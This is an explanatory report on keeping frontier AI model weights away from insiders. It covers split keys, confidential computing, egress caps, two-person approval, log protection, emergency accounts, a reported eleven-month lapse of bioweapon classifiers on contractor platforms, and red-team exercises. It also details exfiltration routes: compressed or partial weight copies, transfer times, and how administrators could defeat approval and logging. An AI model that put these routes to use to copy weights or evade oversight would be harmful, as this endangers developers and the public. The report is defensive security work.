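HPCwire (2023) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had removed direct root access from the management zone of its system. Administrators there use sudo, a command that runs their instructions with root privileges and records them. Someone else still has to read the record to see who did what. If the record stays on the same machine, an administrator with unrestricted root privileges may be able to change it, so it should go straight to a system that others control.

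Guo and colleagues recommend that administrators with root access use a separate, ordinary account for everyday work. This is good practice because mistakes made from an ordinary account do less damage, but it does not separate duties, since the same person holds both accounts. They also recommend asking for a second proof of identity, such as a security key, whenever someone switches accounts inside the system. This hinders a thief with a stolen password, but it does not stop a malicious administrator, who has the key.

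Shared service accounts also break the separation of duties. A service account belongs to a program, which may have wider permissions than the people who use it. NIST warns that these users may indirectly gain more privileges than they were assigned. If 20 researchers can run their own code under one account that can read every checkpoint, each of them can read every checkpoint, and the log will show only the account's name. Google gives each service its own identity and lets only the staff responsible for that service run jobs under that identity.

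### Small teams and rented clusters

Separating duties requires enough staff to assign them to different people. The Missouri Office of Administration's guide to AC-5, *Separation of Duties*, lists six functions that different individuals should perform: development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and provisioning. Seven rows in the table above each need a dedicated administrator, not counting the researchers and engineers who write the training code. With one deputy each for nights and holidays, that makes 14 people.

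Anthropic argued in 2023 that even new AI developers without the resources of a large company could implement two-party control. This is plausible for approvals, which need only a second qualified person to be available. Static separation is more demanding, so a developer with five infrastructure engineers could reserve it for the worst combination of duties, managing identity and keeping logs, perhaps by having an outside firm keep the logs. It could then rely on dynamic rules elsewhere, but it would have to trust five people who know one another well and review each other's work every day.

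Renting a cluster solves part of a developer's staffing problem, because the cloud provider's employees run the buildings and often the host machines. But however well the developer divides its own duties, it still depends on administrators it did not hire. NIST's catalogue includes an optional rule against privileged access by people outside the organisation. Guo and colleagues left this rule out of their draft for clusters, and a developer on rented machines could hardly follow it strictly.

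The provider may divide duties well among its own staff. Google says that nobody can reach its foundational services without another person's approval, even in an emergency. That statement covers Google's own services, and a customer has few ways to verify it. Processors that keep data encrypted while they work on it could reduce the need to trust the provider, but that protection depends on who holds the keys.

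### The cost to research

The most common objection to these controls is that they slow research down. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working out how AI developers could reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. In a May 2025 talk, she said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of American government programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Shah and colleagues report that training a model inside encrypted hardware requires large infrastructure changes and makes the model harder to debug. Anthropic accepts that security can interfere with productivity but believes that creative design can limit the effect.

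None of them gives figures, so it is hard to say how much a given division of duties would slow research. The effect probably varies a great deal between layers. Separating log administrators from identity administrators should hardly affect a researcher's day, but removing her direct access to checkpoints could change how she does every experiment.

Thiergart also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres. Her assessment was informal and is more than a year old. Almost none of the divisions in the table cover a copy on a laptop, because one person controls the machine, the file and the network connection. If slow approvals lead researchers to keep such copies, a strict rule on the cluster could make the weights easier to steal. A developer can check for this by searching staff machines for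 weight files before and after it tightens access.

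## How can stored weights be kept out of any one person's reach?

Storage security starts with having fewer copies of the weights, because a developer cannot guard a copy it does not know about. At SL2, RAND recommends keeping weights off laptops and only on servers with built-in access control and encryption. Researchers may still copy them between such servers if the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches its network for them. From SL3 up, staff cannot make their own copies, and the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers.

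Keeping fewer copies of the weights prevents thefts that depend on a forgotten file, but only if the developer can find every copy, which is difficult while a training run keeps writing new checkpoints. Storage and backup administrators could still steal the weights, because they have to copy files to do their jobs. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy on a poorly protected server, where any access sets off an alert, but many of its experts thought such traps were ineffective.

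### Encryption and separate keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long random number, can read it. RAND asks for 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2, with the keys in a dedicated key management system.

The weights are stored encrypted. One team runs the storage and another runs the key system, so neither team's administrators have both the file and the key. When a training job starts, it proves its identity to the key system, which checks a policy and releases the key. The job then decrypts the weights in memory. Someone who steals a drive or a backup tape gets only encrypted data.

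This assumes the two teams really are separate. An identity administrator could give one account both permissions, or give her own program the identity of an approved job. An administrator with root access to the machine running the job doesn't need the key, because the decrypted weights are in that machine's memory.

A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so it is easier to lock away than terabytes of weights but also easier to steal, and no limit on outgoing data would catch the theft. Changing the key later does not help if the thief already has a file encrypted with the old one. The key team can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it.

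### Splitting a key among several people

If one administrator controls the key, the developer still depends on that person. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to split a key into n shares, one for each of n people. Any k of them can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, in this case 3, and calculates

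f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17,

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is f(0). The shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14.

If the first and third holders meet, they see that the value rises by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 8 gives 5. The first and second holders find a rise of 3 over one step, so they also get 8 − 3 = 5. The second and third also find a slope of 3 and go back two steps to get 11 − 6 = 5.

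From their own share, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, or 10 with a slope of 15, since 25 also leaves a remainder of 8. Each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope. Because the slope was chosen at random, the share makes no secret more likely than any other.

For a larger quorum, the line becomes a curve:

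f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ modulo p,

where s is the secret, the other coefficients are random and p is a prime number larger than any possible secret. A curve of this kind takes k points to determine.

Any k holders can use the key, and any n − k + 1 can make it unusable by losing or withholding their shares. With a quorum of three out of seven, three people can open the file and five can block access. If each holder independently has the 2% chance of betrayal in Nevo's example, the chance that at least one of the seven is willing to steal is about 13%, while the chance that at least three are is about 0.03%.

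Even after a key is split, the person who created the shares may know the whole key, and so may the administrator of the computer on which the holders combine them. Multiparty threshold cryptography avoids the second problem by having each holder compute with their own share, so that the full key never exists in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in its recommended controls, although it places it under software supply-chain security.

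A training cluster also needs its keys whenever a machine fails and a job restarts, which can happen at any hour, so gathering three people each time is impractical. Splitting is better suited to rarely used keys, such as the master key that protects the others or the key that signs the list of approved software.

### ICANN's root-key ceremony

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, holds one such key, a signing key at the top of the system. Computers rely on this key to check that the address they receive for a website is genuine, so a thief could use it to help forge addresses.

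ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, a group meets at one of them for a ceremony:

1. ICANN staff open two safes. One holds the modules, and the other holds the smart cards that activate them. Different staff members can open each safe.
2. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community who do not work for ICANN. At least three of them unlock their own boxes inside the safe and take out their cards.
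3. The group checks a fingerprint of the file it is about to sign. The file contains the keys that another organisation, Verisign, will use for day-to-day signing over the next few months.
4. The cards activate a module, and the module signs the file.
5. The group seals the equipment in tamper-evident bags and returns it to the safes.

ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the script. In the design it adopted in 2010, another seven volunteers held shares of the key to the encrypted backups, and any five of them could restore a backup.

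The signing key never leaves a module in readable form, so three corrupt officers could not steal it. To misuse it, they would need ICANN's staff to let them in and open the safes.

The arrangement has had problems. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe would not open and a locksmith had to drill it. That spring, pandemic travel restrictions kept the officers away, so several sent the keys to their boxes to ICANN and watched remotely while its staff used them. For that ceremony, ICANN's employees had everything they needed to use the signing key, and the safeguard was that outsiders were watching.

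An AI developer could copy this procedure for its master key, but not for the weights themselves. ICANN uses its key a few times a year to sign small files, whereas thousands of processors use a model's weights all day.

### Hardware that checks the software first

Encrypted storage does not protect weights once a program has loaded them. Confidential computing protects them in a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that even the machine's administrator cannot read. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. The key system compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs and releases the weight key only if it finds a match. Altered software has a different fingerprint, so an administrator who installs it does not receive the key.

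RAND's conditions are stricter. The key must be generated inside the protected area and never leave it, the chip must resist physical attack, and the approved code must output only the model's responses. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that the technology would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production, and the versions for GPUs did not protect against physical attack.

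*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the task force Thiergart co-leads, reports that suppliers had not closed that gap by March 2026. Commercial suppliers still do not design against physical attacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also depend on the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights.

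Thiergart and colleagues also point out that a series of operations might together leak data even if each one is approved. One remedy is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip checks the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. Another is to allow only a small set of routines that someone has verified in every combination. A developer could take the second approach without the chip maker's help, but its software might become more complicated.

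Even with perfect hardware, the person who controls the list of approved programs could approve one that prints out the weights, so the list is a good candidate for a split signing key. The developer also has to trust the chip maker, whose built-in keys authenticate the fingerprints.

### Using a model without reading its files

Most staff need a model's answers but not its files. From SL3 up, RAND recommends that every way of working with the weights make copying them difficult, even for authorized users. It describes three designs for doing this.

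The narrowest form of access is through a service that the security team has certified. For ordinary use, the service accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, it offers one function that runs inputs through the model and another that processes gradients, the signals that training uses to correct the weights. Researchers can then improve the model without opening the weights file. This works only if the security team can recognise an interface that leaks weights. RAND warns that a function returning a single weight may look harmless, yet someone could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

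A more flexible design lets researchers run any code on a server that returns very little output. RAND suggests limiting the total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It also suggests a monthly allowance of 1 GB for each researcher and a maximum number of accounts, for example 50. These limits conflict for a 2 TB model, because 1% is 20 GB a year, while 50 researchers using their full allowance would take out 600 GB a year. A developer should set the total first and then divide it among researchers.

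The third design is an isolated room where researchers can work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connection. This suits people who study a model's internal workings. It costs more, and it assumes that nobody can smuggle in a storage device. RAND expects that to become harder to ensure.

RAND would let up to 100 people use the output-limited server and 50 use the isolated room. Only 20 could make full copies, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

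The engineers who maintain an interface can defeat it by adding a function that reveals too much, so RAND recommends that two people approve each change and, from SL4, a wait of at least 24 hours to give others time to object. An administrator who assigns output allowances is also a risk because he could create extra accounts for himself. The fixed maximum number of accounts helps only if he cannot change it.

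### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time, no matter how a thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on text compression, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can have stolen at most 10 GB.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Copying it takes about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes per second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit (0.125 megabytes) per second.

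A thief may not need the whole file. A usable four-bit copy is a quarter of the size of the original. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thinks even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's full size.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 MB/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
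| Full copy | 2 TB | 2.3 days | 185 days |
| Four bits per weight | 500 GB | 14 hours | 46 days |
| RAND's one-tenth assumption | 200 GB | 5.6 hours | 19 days |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 GB | 3.5 hours | 12 days |

An egress limit that seems to give the security team six months may therefore give it less than two weeks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests making the weights harder to compress as well as limiting egress.

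At SL4, RAND proposes a cap of about 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. The 1 Mbit/s connection in the table is roughly 40 times faster. Under the cap, the 200 GB version would take two years to transfer out.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data also restricts answers to customers, which leave through the same connections. A rate of 25 kilobits per second carries about 500 words of uncompressed English a second, so a chatbot that writes 50 words a second for each user could serve only ten people at once. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and cheap, and others ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

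Compression can also help the defender, because text usually compresses much better than weights. A developer can compress the answers before sending them out and set a lower cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model could send only a few bits at a time, in reply to questions from a weaker model outside, which would write the full answer.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief who fully controls the server that runs the model. The size of the weights and the predictability of the server's work help the defender. The thief's main advantage is the enormous number of legitimate requests. A strict cap on outgoing data therefore seems more practical for a training or research cluster, which serves no customers, than for a popular service.

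A network administrator can raise a cap that exists only in software, so RAND's SL4 cap relies on hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth. Someone with access to the building could still add another cable. A developer with several sites should also add up the allowances for all of them, because a thief could take a different part of the model from each site.

These times don't apply if someone carries the weights out, since a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* does not cover physical theft or uploads from developers' laptops. At SL4, RAND would ban phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines that hold weights, and would remove or seal those machines' USB ports. At SL5, it would let any disc or drive leaving the isolated network hold no more than a hundredth of the model.

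RAND also limits the total data leaving that network, by any route, to 50 GB a month. This is rather loose for a 2 TB model, because 500 GB could leave in ten months. A limit set as a percentage of the model's useful size would be safer than a fixed one.

### RAND's measures and later proposals

The table summarises the main measures for weights in RAND's 2024 study. Each level includes the ones before it.

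| Level | Storage and keys | Access and output |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights stay on the organisation's systems, with 128-bit encryption where practical | A log records which account opened them and when |
| SL2 | Servers only, 256-bit encryption, a key management system | Only relevant staff have access, and nobody can edit the log |
| SL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines | Copy-resistant interfaces, several approvals for each full copy |
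| SL4 | Physically separate systems, confidential computing | Output cap in hardware, purpose-built connections to the outside |
| SL5 | A fully isolated network or special hardware modules, no way to recover lost keys | Nobody works alone with the system, and no more than 50 GB leaves the isolated network each month |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

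The hardware modules at SL5 would come closest to putting weights out of everyone's reach. They would hold the weights themselves, not just the keys, and allow only fine-tuning and ordinary use, so no person or group could read the file. However, RAND knew of no working version in 2024 and could not say how such modules would share weights during training.

The SL5 rule against recovering lost keys closes a back door, but it also lets someone destroy the model by destroying the last key. Splitting the key into shares reduces this risk because the key still works if a few shares are lost. A split key arguably complies with the rule, since the spare shares are part of the normal access method.

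Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach that level (SL5). Thiergart and colleagues, who want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, have worked out more of the engineering. Their design keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", areas within an isolated network that run only tested and signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection should prevent theft even if other measures fail. Two people must authorize critical operations on the most capable models. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so compromising one supplier should not be enough to expose it.

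Anything too large for an enclave's outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make training one model across several sites impractical, and Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as an open question. Using drives would also make insiders of the people who carry them, so the developer would have to keep the encryption keys away from those people.

### Secrets that staff carry in their heads

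Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, are valuable but much harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An important technique may fit into a few sentences, and experts at their workshop said the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

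An egress limit of 20 GB a year would let through more than six million pages of text, and a valuable secret may be as short as what Thiergart calls a "couple lines of code". Encryption and split keys can protect a document, but its author can still remember what it says. Confidential computing hides a program from the machine's administrator, but not from the researcher who wrote it. A recorder hidden in a conference room is therefore a much greater threat to insights than to weights.

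Stolen weights are useful sooner than a stolen insight, which takes computing power, data and engineers to apply, but the insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. A criminal group might therefore prefer the weights, and a rival developer the insight. Protecting insights also requires protecting weights, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build them.

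Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defence, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. They define five levels of protection for insights, similar to those for weights. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions or even live on site.

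This resembles splitting a key, but key holders can do their jobs without knowing one another's shares. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that strict compartments are particularly difficult in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

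## Who approves access, and who can override the approval?

Some staff need direct access to the model weights, even when most of their colleagues can work through an interface. The developer needs a way to grant that access for a few hours, withdraw it and check what the person did. It also needs an emergency access route for when the approval system fails, and anyone who controls that route can bypass everyone else's approval.

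### One request, from reason to review

Suppose a checkpoint will not load on the testing servers, and an engineer thinks part of the file is damaged. The usual tools cannot repair it, so she asks for four hours of access to the file.

1. **Reason.** She names the checkpoint, the machine she will use, the repair she has in mind and the fault report that prompted it. "Debugging" would be too vague, because nobody could check it.
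2. **Approver.** The approval software picks a colleague who understands checkpoints and does not report to her or her manager. If she could choose, a dishonest engineer would choose an accomplice, or the colleague who never asks questions.
3. **Decision.** The approver reads the fault report and signs the request with a security key. The signature covers the exact request. NIST describes a check at the moment of release that the reviewer's identity still matches what they reviewed, so that nobody can swap in a different file after the approval.
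4. **Grant.** Her account can now read one file, from one machine, until 6 p.m.
5. **Recording.** A log server that another team controls records the request, the approval and every command she runs.
6. **Expiry.** At six the permission ends, but that may not be enough. NIST points out that when an administrator removes someone from a group, the change may take effect only when that person next opens the file. A program that already has the checkpoint open could go on reading it, so the software also has to close her session.
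7. **Review.** Someone who took no part in the request compares her commands with her stated reason.

NIST calls two-party authorization "dual authorization" and lets each organization decide which commands need it. The developer also has to decide whether the requester counts as one of the two authorized people. A requester who is an authorized administrator can count as one, but a researcher from another team should need two approvers.

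Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including two-party approval for weight access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. Another is hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, which limits how long a stolen session can be used but does not hinder an insider who can sign in again. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

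### Fifty administrators

How much the second person helps depends on who that person can be. Suppose 50 administrators can all request and approve access, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, half the figure in Nevo's example. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

The chance that at least two are willing is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 8.9%.

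If the administrators are split into two groups of 25, one that requests access and one that approves it, a theft needs a willing person in each group. The probability that both groups contain at least one is (1 − 0.99²⁵)² ≈ 4.9%.

These figures hold only if an honest approver always catches a bad request. Suppose instead that careless approvers pass 30% of a lone insider's requests. There is a 30.6% chance that exactly one of the 50 is willing, so the any-two rule fails with probability 8.9% + 0.3 × 30.6% ≈ 18%. The table gives the chance of a theft under each rule if the insiders make one attempt.

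| Rule | Honest approvers catch every bad request | Honest approvers pass 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Any two of the 50, requester picks the approver | 8.9% | 18% |
| 25 request and the other 25 approve | 4.9% | 10% |
| Any two of the 50, software picks the approver at random | 0.2% | 12% |

Selecting the approver at random almost eliminates collusion, because an insider with one accomplice has a 1 in 49 chance of getting that accomplice as the approver. It does not reduce carelessness, which accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

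A lone insider who gets five tries, each with a 30% chance of success, gets through 83% of the time. The any-two rule then fails with probability 34%, compared with 18% when only a single attempt is allowed. A refusal should therefore alert the security team and prevent the requester from trying again with someone else.

The least realistic assumption is that administrators decide independently whether to steal. A recruiter might instead have a 10% chance of targeting a team of 50, with each member then having a 10% chance of giving in and nobody stealing otherwise. The average risk per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one willing thief is 9.9%, and the chance of at least two is 9.7%. Requiring a second person from the same team therefore adds almost no protection. An approver from a different team, whom the recruiter has not reached, would add much more.

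The model also doesn't account for how hard it is to find an accomplice. NIST suggests making this harder by rotating approvers. The 1% and 30% are illustrative, and a developer would have to find its own figures.

### Careless approval

There is little public evidence on how carefully staff review requests for access to weights. The closest evidence concerns AI agents that often stop to ask permission while working on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the more approvals users see, the less attention they give each one. The company responded by automating the safer approvals and restricting what the agent can do at all.

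Someone approving an agent's commands may face dozens of prompts in an afternoon, whereas a request to open a checkpoint should be rare enough to stand out. But a colleague's request brings social pressure that a software prompt does not. The finding supports the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to derive a number to replace the 30%.

A developer may weaken its own approval rule by applying it too widely. If 50 administrators each make four requests a week, they make 10,400 a year. If one of those is malicious, and the administrators share the work of approval evenly, each will review a malicious request about once in 50 years, which is too rare for anyone to stay alert for. Moving routine work to automated services, so that only unusual jobs need a person's approval, would probably improve the reviews more than telling approvers to concentrate.

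A developer could measure how often approvers are careless by planting requests they should refuse. If they approved six out of 20, the estimated error rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%, which is rough but better than an assumption. Replacing approvers with an AI model would avoid mistakes caused by boredom but introduce others.

### Who administers the approval system?

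The chain of permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about runs through the approval system too, because whoever administers it could invent an approver.

A developer can also require two people to authorize administrators' changes, and NIST lists dual authorization for system changes as an option. But software has to enforce that requirement, and whoever administers that software may be able to override it.

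Security engineers try to end the chain with a reference monitor, which NIST defines as a mechanism that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with and that is small enough to test completely. An approval system that connects to staff directories, chat software and fault reports is unlikely to be that small. The key system that protects the weights is a better candidate. It can verify the two signatures itself and release the key only if both are valid. An administrator of the approval system could then delay or lose a request, but could not forge an approval.

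The key system still needs a list of people whose signatures count. If an identity administrator can edit that list, he can register a second security key under a false name and approve his own requests. Changes to the list should therefore need approval from a quorum that includes people outside his team.

NIST also describes mandatory access control, under which people who have access cannot pass it on or change the rules. An organisation can still exempt trusted people from some or all of these restrictions. The chain of approval ends with those people, so the developer should keep the group small and know exactly who can add to it.

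Another of NIST's options is to allow changes to permission lists and key settings only while the system is offline. Nobody could change them secretly, because everyone who uses the weights would notice the interruption. This would be expensive on a training cluster but practical for an archive of finished models.

### Protecting the log

The identity system can undermine the log in the same way. If the log server gets its list of administrators from the identity system, an identity administrator can add himself to that list. The log server needs its own list of accounts, which the identity team cannot edit.

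NIST asks organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert named staff when they detect any of these. It also lists optional measures, each of which leaves a gap.

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Store the log on a separate machine | The weight server's administrator edits the record | The log machine's administrator edits it |
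| Use a different operating system there | One software flaw opens both machines | A flaw in the log software |
| Write to discs that accept data only once | Anyone changes an old record | Someone destroys the disc |
| Sign a fingerprint of the records | Anyone alters them unnoticed | Whoever holds the signing key signs a false version |
| Give most administrators read-only access | They delete what they only need to read | The few with wider access delete it |
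| Require two people to move or delete records | One person clears the log | Two people collude |

NIST counts a recordable disc as write-once media, but not a USB drive with a write-protect switch, because someone can flip the switch. Its requirement that two people take part in deleting records does not apply where public safety calls for an immediate response. An emergency is unlikely to require deleting the record of who opened a model's weights, so an AI developer could apply the two-person rule without exceptions.

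None of these measures helps if the system never recorded the action. NIST lets designated staff change which events a system logs, for example to save resources. Someone with that power can stop new records from appearing without altering old ones. Changes to logging settings should therefore require two people, and the weight server should shut down when it cannot reach the log, which NIST lists as an option after a logging failure.

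Anthropic has a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by insiders (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Central logs would make it easier to connect a request in one system with a copy in another. They would also give a few administrators power over the whole record, which makes it more important to separate those administrators from everyone else.

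### Emergency accounts

If the approval service crashes, the engineer who can repair it may need a permission that only that service can grant. An emergency account solves this by overriding the normal controls. NIST calls the general method an audited override and leaves each organisation to define who may use it and when. Its example conditions are threats to human life and to the organisation's ability to carry out critical work.

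An emergency account is especially dangerous if one person can use it unnoticed. The developer can seal its password and security key in separate tamper-evident envelopes and keep them in two safes, each controlled by a different team. A broken seal shows that someone has opened an envelope, but only if somebody checks the safes.

A quorum gives stronger protection but may not be available at night. Suppose five people hold shares of the credential, and each has an independent 60% chance of being reachable at 3 a.m. A quorum of two will then be available 91% of the time, and a quorum of three 68%. Paying people to be on call would raise these figures and is probably safer than lowering the quorum to one.

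Any use of the account should alert a team that does not hold the credentials. The alert must not depend on systems the account can control, since a thief would disable it first. The next day, someone outside the repair team should check that the emergency was real, read the list of commands and replace the credentials. Some organisations instead create a new account for each emergency. An older edition of NIST's catalogue, reproduced in SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4*, calls for the system to remove or disable such accounts automatically after a set time.

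The developer should also limit the emergency account to restarting services and restoring settings. The account should not be able to obtain the key to the weights, because repairing the approval service does not require reading them. If a repair does need the weights, it can usually wait until two people are available.

Speed matters much more when revoking access than when granting it. NIST warns organisations to consider the risk of requiring dual authorization when safety depends on an immediate response, and separately calls for them to disable high-risk individuals' accounts within a set time. An AI developer could let any one security officer suspend an account, stop a job or disconnect a network, but require two people to restore access. An officer could misuse this power to disrupt a training run, but the developer can reverse a suspension, unlike a theft.

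### Orders from executives

A chief executive can give orders to both the requester and the approver, so a developer also has to decide which orders from senior leadership its systems should block.

A chief executive acting alone should not be able to order:

- a full copy of the weights, or access to them for himself or anyone else
- a change to the list of approvers or the members of a quorum
- the use of an emergency account
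- a lasting exemption from a control, or a halt to logging
- the removal of the person who is reviewing his own access

An executive should still be able to stop a training run or cut off access alone, for the same reason that the security officer should. He can also be one of the people who approve a full copy, as RAND recommends, provided that his approval is never enough on its own.

The software can treat executives like any other user, so that an order in a chat message has no effect until someone files a request. But it cannot stop a chief executive from threatening to dismiss an approver who refuses. That threat would be less useful if the quorum included someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a director or someone at an outside firm. A waiting period would give the other approvers time to tell the board. A chief executive with a compliant board could still replace everyone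 involved, but not quickly or in secret.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a lasting exemption had gone unnoticed for about eleven months. It affected conversations between models and the contractors whose ratings and messages help train them, but did not concern model weights.

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run on contractor platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without screening that could have stopped even a less capable threat actor.

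The cause was a flag (a setting attached to the traffic) that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. The transcripts still existed, but nothing in them reached a reviewer.

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people had sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

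That conclusion is plausible, but the sample is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, which matter most. Anthropic acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired a threat actor, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

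The ordinary review process missed the gap too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, while the filters were still off, and the company has since admitted it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It raised its February rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. That seems right, since a review can only cover the routes the reviewers know about.

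Unlike the engineer's four-hour request, the flag did not expire, and it removed the record along with the control. If the flag had lapsed every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it three times during the eleven months, and might have asked why contractors' traffic carried it. A daily count of unfiltered exchanges would have shown about 400,000, which should have looked odd for a setting meant for internal use. Either measure could still have failed, because a busy approver can renew a flag as carelessly as he approves a request.

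On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. For weights, a developer could list every account, program and route that can bypass an approval, give each an owner and an expiry date, and make sure that none of these exemptions also switches off the log. The list should include any exemptions held by the people who run the developer's security exercises.

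## How independent must a security exercise be, and what happened when it was not?

A developer can test whether an insider could copy its weights by staging a theft. It puts a dummy file of realistic size where a checkpoint would be and asks a team to take it. The people who arrange the exercise have knowledge, and often access, that their colleagues lack, so the exercise itself creates insider risk.

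The attacking team, or red team, tries to take the file. The defenders, or blue team, are the staff who would have to notice a real theft, and they don't know a test is under way. A control team of a few people plans the exercise, knows everything about it and can stop it. Each control the attackers meet, such as the approval software or the log server, has a control owner, the person or team responsible for running it. Afterwards, a judge decides whether the defences held. An exercise administrator is anyone who plans, runs or supports the exercise and holds privileged access while doing so.

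Combining these roles can make the result unreliable. A control owner who joins the attacking team knows the weak spots but may prefer not to expose them, and one who acts as judge is assessing their own work. A defender on the control team knows when to expect an attack, and an attacker on the control team can approve their own requests for help.

The control team must be able to call off the defenders if they notice a simulated theft and start shutting down the cluster, but someone with that power could also call them off during a real theft by claiming it is a test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on banks, addresses a related problem. If staff detect the test, the control team must have officials from outside the bank validate its plan for continuing in secret. An AI developer could give a director a sealed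 list of its exercises and require the head of the defenders to check it before standing down.

### What three sets of rules require

NIST offers federal agencies the option of requiring independent assessors. These assessors must have no real or apparent conflict of interest in the system's development, operation or management, and they may not assess their own work. They can come from inside the organisation, so independence seems to depend on their relationship to the system rather than on who employs them. Outside assessors are not automatically independent either, because NIST also considers whether the system's owner took part in hiring them or could influence them. A small organisation that cannot find impartial staff can have independent experts review the results instead.

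A separate NIST option applies the same idea to penetration tests, in which testers look for weaknesses an attacker could use. Open Security Architecture, an unofficial guide to the catalogue, says this option is meant for high-impact systems.

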